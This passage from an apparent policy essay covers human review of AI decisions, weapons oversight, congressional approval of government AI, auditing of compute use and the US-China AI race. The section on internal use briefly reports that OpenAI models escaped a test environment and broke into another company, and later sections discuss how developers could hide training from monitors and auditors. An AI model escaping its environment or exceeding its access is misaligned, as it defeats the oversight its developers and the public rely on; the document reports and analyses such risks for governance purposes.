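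A little arithmetic shows why review gets harder to justify as models improve. Say the software gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of those and wrongly changes a share *w* of the decisions that were right. Then

change in accuracy = *c* × *e* − *w* × (1 − *e*)

If the software gets 10% of decisions wrong (*e* = 10%), a reviewer who catches half of the mistakes (*c* = 50%) and spoils 3% of the good decisions (*w* = 3%) raises accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. If the software improves until *e* = 1%, the same reviewer lowers accuracy by about 2.5 points. The reviewer is still worth having if the decisions are refusals of medical cover and a wrongful refusal does more than six times as much harm as an unneeded approval.

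That assumes the reviewer catches half of the mistakes, which may be optimistic. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
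| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

More experienced reviewers did better, but even the best group missed more than half of the cases in which human review was supposed to make a difference.

Hiring decisions seem to follow a similar pattern. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job applicants with advice from simulated AI systems, some of which favored one racial group. Participants chose applicants of different races equally often without biased advice, but followed the system's preference up to 90% of the time when it was biased.

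Language models can have the same effect on professionals. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Doctors who got GPT-4o advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for those who got correct advice. The trial is small, and GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026. It's hard to say whether the effect would be larger or smaller with newer models. They make fewer errors, but reviewers who rarely see an error may stop looking, and a capable model's errors are probably harder to spot.

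### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who can't catch mistakes may still be useful to a company as somebody to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The operator behind the wheel had been streaming a television show, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, although the company kept the car's automatic emergency braking off whenever the computer was driving and relied on the operator to step in. She was careless, but Uber had designed a job that required a person to watch a car drive itself for hours and then react within seconds.

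An oversight rule that only requires a person's name on a form encourages more jobs of this kind. The company gets the machine's speed, and when something goes wrong it can blame an employee who could have intervened. Civil liability reduces this benefit, because an employer usually pays for its employees' negligence, but regulators and the public may still wrongly blame the employee.

A rule that requires real review gives a company a reason to pay for software that makes review faster. Suppose an insurer's software recommends 10,000 refusals a month, and the doctors who review them cost $150 an hour. At 1.2 seconds each, review costs about $500 a month. At ten minutes each, it costs $250,000 and occupies about ten doctors full-time. A system that linked each recommendation to the pages of the medical record that support it, so that a doctor could check it in four minutes, would then save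 the insurer $150,000 a month. An insurer whose doctors only sign would save practically nothing and wouldn't pay extra for that system.

Human oversight rules could reward safety work at frontier developers mainly by raising demand for models whose advice can be checked. Banks and hospitals that had to check advice properly would pay more for such models, which would give developers a commercial reason to do research that they now do mostly out of caution.

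However, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. A persuasive but worthless explanation also gets a doctor to sign faster. So unless somebody measures how many mistakes reviewers catch, the duty to keep a person in charge won't create demand for explanations that help them catch more.

### Testing whether a review is real

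An obvious first step is to record how often reviewers disagree with the software. If they never disagree in 10,000 cases, that is strong evidence that nobody is reading the cases. A rate above zero is ambiguous. Suppose one insurer's software is wrong 1% of the time and its reviewers catch every error, while another's is wrong 10% of the time and its reviewers catch a tenth of the errors. Both insurers would record a 1% disagreement rate. A legal minimum rate would do more harm than good, because reviewers could meet it by overturning cases at random.

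A better test is to plant mistakes. Airport screening systems insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether the screeners notice. An insurer could slip 200 wrong refusals into its doctors' queue and intercept any they approve before patients receive them. The first insurer's doctors would catch nearly all of them, and the second's would catch about 20. None of the laws described above requires such a test.

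Reviewers also need permission to disagree with the algorithm. STAT reported in 2023 that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm had predicted. UnitedHealth said the algorithm didn't make coverage decisions. But employees who often depart from the prediction will miss such a target, so the algorithm can largely determine coverage even if employees make the formal decisions. An inspector should therefore ask how the company pays and promotes its reviewers, as well as how long they spend on each case.

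People in charge of critical decisions need information that the software hasn't already filtered, and it helps if they form an opinion before seeing the AI's suggestion. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found, in a study of 199 people, that designs which made participants think before accepting the AI's suggestion, for instance by committing to an answer first, reduced over-reliance. Participants liked those designs least. Companies probably won't like them either, because the extra thinking takes up most of the time that the AI was meant to save.

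A dismissal or a planned operation can easily wait ten minutes, or even a day, for a person to review it. Finding time for review is harder in AI research, as in the case of the engineer who has 72 seconds to approve each change that an agent proposes. In war, there may be no time for review.

### Weapons

The United States applies its strictest rule to nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using them. Congress made it policy in the defense act for fiscal year 2025 that AI shouldn't compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out such decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

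The joint statement is narrower than the American policy. It covers only the decision to use the weapons, while the word "informing" in the American text extends that policy to the warnings and analysis a president sees first. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of an attack is in much the same position as Dratsch's radiologists. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false, partly because he knew a real attack would have involved far more, which the system didn't take into account. The joint statement also provides no way to check what either country's command system does.

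For other weapons, the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it does not require a person to approve each shot. A weapon may select and attack targets by itself if senior officials have reviewed it before development and again before the military fields it. Some systems are exempt from that review, including certain defenses that a person supervises and can stop, and the deputy secretary can waive it if there is an urgent military need.

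The case for that flexibility is that a ship under attack by dozens of missiles can't wait for a sailor to approve each interception. But people supervising such weapons can fail to catch their errors. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet returning to base as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both of its crew. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they trusted the system.

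Requiring human approval for a nuclear launch adds a lot of safety and little harmful delay, because a commander has no good reason to launch before the president has had time to think. In air defense, a ship could be lost while its crew waits for approval to fire. A better rule there may be to limit where and for how long the weapon can fire by itself, so that a person makes the important judgment before the attack begins.

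### Should legislatures approve government AI?

Because individual reviewers fail, Green proposes that institutions oversee the use of algorithms. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and get public approval.

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, an essay from the research organization Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), applies a similar idea to the US federal government. It responds to the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. A federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction against the designation on 26 March 2026. Much of the debate about the dispute concerns substantive rules, such as whether the military should use language models in lethal autonomous weapons. The essay argues that Congress can't foresee every such question and should vote on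 particular systems.

Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", perhaps criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. Using AI for these would be illegal by default. To get a deployment approved, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards and test results, who may operate it and for what. Congress would then have to pass an ordinary law approving that deployment. Testing and simple, narrow systems would be exempt. Officials who willfully broke the ban, and vendors who willfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

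Soldiers and civil servants can refuse illegal orders, and they have reason to, since they may go to prison for obeying. A president who wanted to investigate 10,000 political opponents would need many people to cooperate, and some would refuse or talk to the press. An obedient AI system could do the same work with a handful of operators. A human reviewer inside the agency offers little protection, because the president's appointees choose the reviewer.

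The default would also change incentives. If the government does nothing, the system stays off, so the agency and its vendor have to produce something that skeptical legislators can understand. Vendors might not bother to develop systems that Congress could reject, so the essay recommends paying generously for prototypes.

The essay concedes that gridlock is a reasonable objection. Because of the filibuster, 41 senators could block a useful system for unrelated reasons. An approved model might also be out of date within a year. The essay proposes letting Congress approve some changes in advance, such as security fixes, and creating a congressional office of AI experts with separate majority and minority staff. When one party controls both Congress and the presidency, Congress might instead approve whatever it is sent. The scheme must also become law, and a president who wants these systems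 could veto it.

The case for accepting delay is strongest for prosecutions and domestic surveillance. The government manages these without advanced AI today, so waiting a year would mean forgoing some efficiency, while later elections might be unable to undo the damage from a system built to target opponents. The case is weaker for tasks such as defending government networks, because attacks would continue while the government waited for a vote.

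## How could a regulator check that the rules are followed?

A limit on what companies may do with AI has little effect if nobody can tell when they break it. An inspector would have to observe different things for different rules.

| Rule | What someone has to observe | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Notice or approval before training | A large training run | Chips, power use, cloud bills |
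| Approval before release | A model on sale | In public |
| Waiting period | Which model each internal job uses, and when the company finished it | The company's servers and records |
| Research-compute cap | The purpose of every sizable job, and the total computing power | The company's records, checked against its chips |
| Human oversight rule | Whether a person really considered a decision | Review times, planted mistakes |

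A very large training run is hard to hide. A run at the usual American threshold might occupy 100,000 chips for twelve days, and few companies have that many chips. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists this concentration among the reasons why computing power suits verification, along with its being measurable.

Developers can keep improving their algorithms while they wait to start a big training run. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) warns that progress could jump when the regulator allows the run, and that thieves could steal the unused algorithms in the meantime. To slow research on algorithms, a regulator has to know what companies do between big runs.

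### Why internal use is harder to see than release

Outsiders can see when a model is released, but they usually learn about internal use only when something goes wrong. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that the models that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July were versions the public never had access to. If the models hadn't broken into another company, outsiders might never have heard of the escape.

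Inspecting a model only at release may also be too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that even storing a powerful model's weights can pose an unacceptable risk of theft.

A waiting period is especially hard to check. Lifland explains that an auditor would have to confirm that no internal job runs the restricted model and that jobs labeled as customer use really are for customers. The auditor would also have to make sure that the company wasn't using models already on sale, its own or a rival's, to do research and then bringing the results in-house. All of this assumes that the auditor knows about every chip the company uses.

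A violation can also involve little computing. A company with 100,000 chips could run a banned model on 1,000 of them, which might be enough for hundreds of research agents. An auditor who overlooked that 1% would make only a small error in checking a cap on research computing, but could miss a serious breach of a waiting period.

Some of the records a regulator would need already exist. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. But OpenAI keeps those records itself, so a regulator would need a way to check that they are complete.

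### Accounting for every chip-hour

Larsen and Dean propose a system called verified compute allocation disclosures, which works much like audited accounts. The unit is the chip-hour, or one chip in use for one hour.

The company first logs every job, recording its chip-hours, chip type, time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it also logs the code and data. If an AI agent started the job, the company records which agent it was, so an auditor can trace a chain of automated experiments back to its origin.

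The company then uses AI and human reviewers to label each job as capabilities work or something else. It also estimates how much of its computing power was idle, including spare chips and new racks that staff hadn't started using.

Next, it converts different chips into a common unit. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Suppose a company uses 100,000 hours of an older chip to serve customers and 40,000 hours of a newer one for research. Research takes 29% of the hours, but half of the computing power if the newer chip does 2.5 times as much work per hour. The right conversion ratio can depend on the job, which is one reason Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the ratios they use.

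An outside auditor could check the company's records, and the company would publish a report of the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Each report would also give an estimated error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

The simplest check is to compare the chip-hours a company reports with the total its chips could have run. A company with 100,000 identical chips has 33.6 million chip-hours available in two weeks. If its log covers 29.2 million and it reports 2.4 million as idle, 2 million are unaccounted for, or about 6% of the total.

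It is harder to check whether the labels are right. For each report, the company would randomly pick about 30 projects labeled as non-capabilities work, weighted by the computing power they use, and describe them. A mislabeled project that used 10% of the computing in that category would have a 96% chance of being among 30 picks. One that used 1% would have only a 26% chance in a single report, but would almost certainly appear at least once in a year of fortnightly reports. Somebody would still have to recognize the project as capabilities work from its description.

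Anthropic's share prospectus provides a rough version of these accounts. Tom's Hardware calculates from it that serving customers took at most 27% of the company's $8.95 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026, and that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion. But these figures are in dollars and don't separate safety research from capabilities research. Anthropic also doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

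### What a 6% error would mean

Larsen and Dean think this basic version is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies a strong reason to cheat. A company could leave some computing out of the log, use someone else's computers, or label capabilities research as something else. Executives might lie, or staff might hide a project from them. Labels can also become inaccurate in the company's favor without anyone intending to deceive. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure.

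The effect on a 15% cap on research compute depends on what the 6% refers to. The table shows how long the cap would delay work that would otherwise have taken a year, for a company that cut capabilities research from 64% of its computing power to meet the cap. It again assumes that research speed varies with the square root of computing power.

| Error | True share when the company reports 15% | Delay |
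|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 13 months |
| 6% of the reported share | 15.9% | 12 months |
| 6% of all computing power | 21% | 9 months |

In the worst case, a cheating company would do research with 40% more computing than the 15% cap allows, but the cap would still achieve about two-thirds of its purpose. To be sure that nobody exceeded 15%, the regulator would have to set the reported limit at 9%, which would penalize honest companies. The same error would weaken a tighter cap more. If the cap were 5%, a company could use more than twice its allowance.

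Nobody has tested the 6% estimate on a real company. Larsen and Dean published their plan quickly because they consider the problem urgent, and they say they aren't very confident in any given detail. The figure is better treated as a design goal than as evidence of what an auditor could achieve.

One proposal is for companies to put the reports into their SB 53 safety frameworks first, then move them to documents that carry more serious liability, such as financial disclosures. A chief executive who has to answer for the numbers would probably want staff to check them carefully. That would help uncover projects that staff hide from management, but it would help less if the chief executive wants to cheat.

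### Who decides what counts as capabilities research?

A binding cap gives companies a strong financial incentive to label capabilities research as safety work. If a company at the 15% limit can relabel another 5% of its computing this way, it can do a third more capabilities research without reporting a breach. The company therefore shouldn't make the final decision about what counts as safety work.

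In Larsen and Dean's plan, the company classifies its own jobs and the auditor verifies the results. They define capabilities research broadly, which settles many disputes in advance. They argue that exactly where the line between permitted and prohibited work falls matters little, as long as no permitted work has large effects on capabilities.

Tech Trenches notes that Amodei, in his essay on Anthropic's 14-day trial, suggests that an evaluator could judge the distinction but doesn't say that anyone checks the 14 days or logs which jobs used the new model.

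The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would instead list the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Companies that exceeded a threshold would have incentives to move resources elsewhere. A list gives companies more certainty and leaves ordinary engineering alone. But it can miss new methods, and the people who write it would need to know in advance which research is dangerous.

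It would probably work best if the regulator defined capabilities research and the auditor applied the definition. Doubtful projects would count as capabilities research until the company showed otherwise, so some safety teams would have to wait for a ruling. A small guaranteed allowance for safety work could protect them from this delay, provided the auditor checked how they used it.

Regulators also need basic facts about how companies use AI in research before they can set sensible limits. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

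### Dating a model by its fingerprint

In annawang's proposal, a hash identifies each model. Suppose a company files a new model's hash on 1 March and must wait 60 days, until 30 April, before using the model for research. On 10 April an auditor picks a research server at random and calculates the hash of the model running on it. If the hash matches the March filing, the company has broken the rule, and if it matches nothing on file, the company is using a model it never registered.

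The filing proves only that the model existed on 1 March. To find out who is using it, the auditor also needs access to the servers and a full list of servers to choose from. Companies also compress models to run them more cheaply, which changes the weights and therefore the hash. They would have to register each compressed copy and show which original it came from, or an auditor would mistake many copies of registered models for unregistered ones.

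A company might also claim that a new model isn't capable enough to need a waiting period. annawang proposes a penalty if the claim turns out to be wrong, but doesn't specify its size. The regulator would then need capability tests as well as fingerprints, since a hash contains no information about what a model can do.

A regulator could use a single log to check compliance with both a waiting period and a cap if the log recorded which model each job used. This would be convenient because elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, think that combining the two would work best if politics allowed it.

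### Cloud providers and chip locations

An auditor should check a developer's own list of chips against other records. A developer that rents computing gets bills for it, and the cloud provider has its own record of who rented which chips and for how long. If the provider's total is 10% higher than the developer's log, the developer should explain the difference.

Cloud companies already keep records of computing use for billing, but these wouldn't usually show whether a job was safety research or capabilities research. The US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training large models, but the rule appears never to have taken effect. Cloud companies also may not be independent of the developers they serve. Google, for example, supplies chips to Anthropic while competing with it. Meta and xAI run large data centers of their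 own, so a regulator would have no outside provider to ask about much of their computing.

Chip location checks could help fill in the list. In one method, a server sends a message to a chip and times the reply, which includes a code that only that chip can produce. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A slow reply proves little, because ordinary network delays could explain it.

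The Chip Security Act, a bill to prevent smuggling to China, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are. Site inspections, sworn company statements or signals from the chips would qualify, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). The signals are the hardest of these to evade, and a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that they were also the cheapest. Chipmakers would have to report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

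In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia hasn't confirmed Foster's account, but according to Infobae, it has confirmed that Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their own chips, can identify the country a chip is in.

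The bill is now close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman whose approval it needed has agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century. With a location check, a regulator could learn that 5,000 chips are in Ohio, for example, but not what anyone is doing with them.

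### Hardware that could report its use

Researchers are also trying to prove what chips are doing without trusting the company's records. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives the example of proving a claim that a set of chips is only running finished models (inference), not training new ones.

Kimpson (2026) tested this claim in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using a coil that measures the electric current going into an AI chip. He recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. A program that had learned only what permitted work looks like flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training he had disguised in five ways. When he hid training among inference jobs, the program detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

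The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is excellent for a prototype, but at the same rate a data center with 100,000 separately monitored chips would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on a sample that contains only permitted work. When Kimpson included training in the sample, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

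For a research-compute cap, a bigger limitation is that much AI research is inference. When an agent writes code for the next model, the chips do the same kind of work as when it writes code for a customer. OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power used for writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months, according to Transformer. A current sensor could help enforce a ban on training, but on its own it couldn't distinguish research from work for customers.

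*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a more ambitious system, which would copy the data traveling between servers and send it to a closed checking environment. There, it would repeat some of the computations and compare the results. It would release only a report in a format both sides had agreed on. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a December overview, David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes that tools of this sort aren't ready to deploy. He says he isn't an expert, but the published prototypes support his conclusion.

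### Whistleblowers

A hidden research project needs people as well as chips, and those people could report it. Suppose 50 employees know about a breach and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 64%. If AI agents do most of the work and only five people know, the chance falls to 10%. Whistleblowing may therefore become less reliable as research becomes more automated, even though regulators would need it most then.

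California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed an unlogged cluster of chips might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer for reporting a suspected violation to the authorities, but perhaps not for reporting something dangerous but legal.

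EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August. A US federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect AI workers nationwide, but it appears not to have passed.

Congress may do more to encourage reports of chip smuggling. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines their information leads to and bar employers from punishing them. The government would have to open an investigation into a credible report within 60 days, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Because SB 53 fines are capped at $1 million, the same reward for an SB 53 violation would be at most $300,000, which probably wouldn't persuade many well-paid researchers to risk their careers.

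| Source of evidence | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers' internal logs and cloud bills | Exist, but for the companies' own purposes |
| Verified compute reports | Proposal |
| Filing model fingerprints with an auditor | Proposal that uses existing technology |
| Chip location checks | Country-level tool exists; a pending bill would require checks |
| Current sensors that detect training | Prototype |
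| Network taps with a closed checking environment | Design |
| Whistleblower protection | In force in California and the EU; federal bills pending |

### Secrets, privacy and control of computing

A complete log of a developer's experiments would be extremely valuable to a rival because it would show which ideas the company had tried and how much computing power it had used on each. Zvi thinks trade secrets are a large part of why embedded evaluators have received less access than developers promised, even from companies with no misconduct to hide.

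Larsen and Dean's plan reduces this problem by publishing only totals and descriptions of non-capabilities projects. But even totals could reveal that a company was preparing a large training run. The regulator could see the totals immediately and publish them a few months later, but until then, rivals who were slowing down in return would have to trust the regulator.

The log would also attract thieves, and each auditor with access would give them another person to target. Keeping the log inside the company and having auditors work there would lower that risk, but it would also make it easier for the company to control what the auditors saw.

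Customers' privacy limits what an auditor can check. Some customers, such as hospitals, may pay for a service that doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. Larsen and Dean propose logging how much text these customers process but not the text itself, so an auditor couldn't read the conversations to confirm that an account belonged to a real customer. Checking the identity and payments of the largest such accounts seems a reasonable compromise, since a small account can't hide much computing.

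The Chip Security Act wouldn't let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Infobae reports that Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require a license to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its license before connecting. That could stop a stolen chip or an illegal training run, but it could also let a government cut off a university or company it disliked. A flaw in the licensing system might give hackers the same power. Nvidia argued in 2025 that chips should have no kill switches, partly for this reason.

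In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues support faster development of verification technology but warn against creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. Auditing the records of a few frontier developers would fit that advice better than requiring a license for every advanced chip. Audits would miss developers who refused to register, so the government would still need to know who owns very large numbers of chips, but it wouldn't need the ability to switch off individual chips.

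## Would slowing down in one country hand the lead to another?

Even a perfectly enforced American rule would bind only developers that American law can reach. Chinese developers would carry on, and if they overtook American ones, the most capable models would come from companies that hadn't followed the rule. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States can't have a moratorium without losing its edge to China, according to Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), which cites Reuters.

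The country in the lead could break into other countries' networks before those countries could defend them, or supply the world with models that reflect its censorship. Anthropic argues that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and hack foreign governments. If China took the lead, the dangers that prompted the United States to slow down would still arise, but from developers the United States couldn't regulate.

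Amodei wants a slowdown, but he accepts much of the objection that slowing down in one country could hand the lead to another. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes." How much the United States can slow down without losing its lead therefore depends on how long that lead is, and on whether China would slow down too.

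### How much of China's progress is copying?

In December, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers were about six to seven months behind American ones, or a couple of months more when counting models that American companies keep in-house. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at only two to three months. If China kept its present pace, a six-month American slowdown would erase most or all of the lead.

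But China probably wouldn't keep up that speed, because its developers learn a lot from American models. They train their models on the answers of better ones (distillation), buy training data a few months late at a fraction of the price, and pick up techniques that American companies have already tested. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. It estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

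Much of that estimate comes from the Institute for Progress. It calculates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a 13-month lead based on past trends, and that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months. The 6.5-month figure is less certain because there is little evidence on what distillation achieves.

Suppose American companies had to test each finished model for six months before releasing it. Chinese developers would spend those months copying older models, while American researchers could already use the new one. The gap between the two countries' best models would stay about the same or even grow. It would look smaller to customers, because the newest American model on sale would be six months older than it would be without the rule, and a Chinese model might match it.

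A limit on research shrinks the lead more because it slows the leader, while followers can still copy everything the leader releases. According to ChinaTalk, the United States would probably stay ahead anyway, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, each halving of it shortens the lead by about 3.3 months. Cutting research from 64% of a company's computing power to 15%, as in the earlier example of a research-compute cap, would then shorten the lead by nearly seven months. Copying could wipe out most of the remaining six or so, but copying alone can't take a follower past the company it copies.

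Recent delays in China fit this account. Z.AI (also called Zhipu) missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Another source said the safeguards had also slowed its rival Moonshot, which had switched from distilling Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to distilling Google's and Meta's. (Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its K3 model.) A release delay that applied to only some American companies would therefore achieve little, since Chinese developers could copy the others.

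If better safeguards against distillation keep working, delaying a release would deprive China of less, but the American lead would be closer to 13 months than to seven. Anthropic says its own safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

### Can more computing power make up for lost time?

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the real American advantage is having nine times as much AI computing power as China, not its head start of a few months. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. An American lab that gave up some of its head start could then match Chinese research speed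 with part of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security.

Slowing down may also set a country back less than it seems to. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A lead isn't worth much if spies can copy the models and the research behind them overnight, so time spent securing both would help protect it.

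Whether the computing advantage survives a cap depends on how tight the cap is. Parrack's 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, so the table uses the same square-root rule as the earlier estimates of a cap's effect. It assumes that labs in both countries initially spend 64% of their computing power on research, and that a cap cuts this share to 15% for American labs.

| Comparison | US computing power relative to China's | US research speed relative to China's, no cap | With a 15% cap in the US only |
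|---|---|---|---|
| Top labs, as the Institute for Progress counts them | 16 times | 4 times | 1.9 times |
| Each country's total | 9 times | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| One leading lab in each country | 3.5 times | 1.9 times | 0.9 times |
| One leading US lab against four equal Chinese labs that pool their chips | 0.9 times | 0.9 times | 0.5 times |

By Parrack's figure for individual labs, a 15% cap would leave an American lab slightly slower than its Chinese rival. A cap of about 18% would make them equal, and a 37% cap would give the American lab twice as much research computing as its rival. His argument therefore supports a moderate cap better than a tight one.

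Parrack raises three objections to his own argument. The first, illustrated by the last row, is that China might pool its computing power while the United States can't. A government can order companies to share chips, but American developers that tried to merge their research would probably run into antitrust law. The second is that export controls might fail and let China build up its computing power during the slowdown. The third is that the United States might lose its lead by accident, which could happen quite easily if officials set a cap on the assumption that China was nine months behind when it was only two.

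The Asia Society disputes Parrack's premise that an advantage in computing power preserves a lead. It argues that the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three, even though the United States has denied China chips. Copying could explain much of that narrowing, in which case the advantage would matter more once copying became harder. The size of the advantage is also uncertain. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of only about three to one, though CSIS thinks the gap in computing power is larger.

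### Would developers move abroad?

American developers could respond to a strict rule by moving their research to a country without one. None appears to have done this over a safety law, but Chinese developers have shown how easily computing can move abroad. When export controls kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, Chinese developers rented them in Malaysia and Indonesia. Now that the US government has restricted these rentals too, the Chinese developer Moonshot is trying harder to rent in Europe, according to The Business Times.

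The new American restriction covers any company whose ultimate parent is Chinese, even if the chips are in Malaysia. Congress could take the same approach to safety by capping the research compute an American developer uses anywhere in the world. To escape the cap, the developer would have to move its headquarters abroad as well as its chips, and Congress could still bar it from selling in the United States.

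*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their frontier AI rules. A country that tried to attract developers with lax rules would then have no advanced chips to offer them. This would work only while a few cooperating countries control the supply of advanced chips.

### What export controls contribute

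Export controls could lengthen the American lead and so make room for a slowdown. The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a license to supply chips to foreign data centers that rent Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

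ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad make up a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. Each tenth of this rented computing that the rule stops would put China's supply for frontier work a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028, so stopping half would add five or six months. This delay is in computing power, and the effect on the models themselves could be smaller.

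It is unclear how much the rule will stop. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos to show. A generous reading of that exemption could let a lot through, because the company that runs the two largest rented sites in Malaysia gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that is probably ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Chinese companies can apparently still rent chips inside the United States. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* adds that middlemen may be able to lease computing in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

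Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, projects how many times as much computing power the United States would have as Chinese firms:

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

By 2030, growth in Chinese chipmaking could matter as much as American policy. Critics of American chip export controls, including Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that they push China to become self-sufficient sooner. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* adds that, without a clear path to superintelligence, strict controls may be ineffective and cut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. The controls look most useful over the next two or three years, so a slowdown that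 depends on them would have to start soon.

A slowdown might never start if officials keep waiting for a bigger lead. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and none of them had a clear answer. She argues that anxiety about China matters more in this debate than measurements of the lead, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation.

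### How much time is needed?

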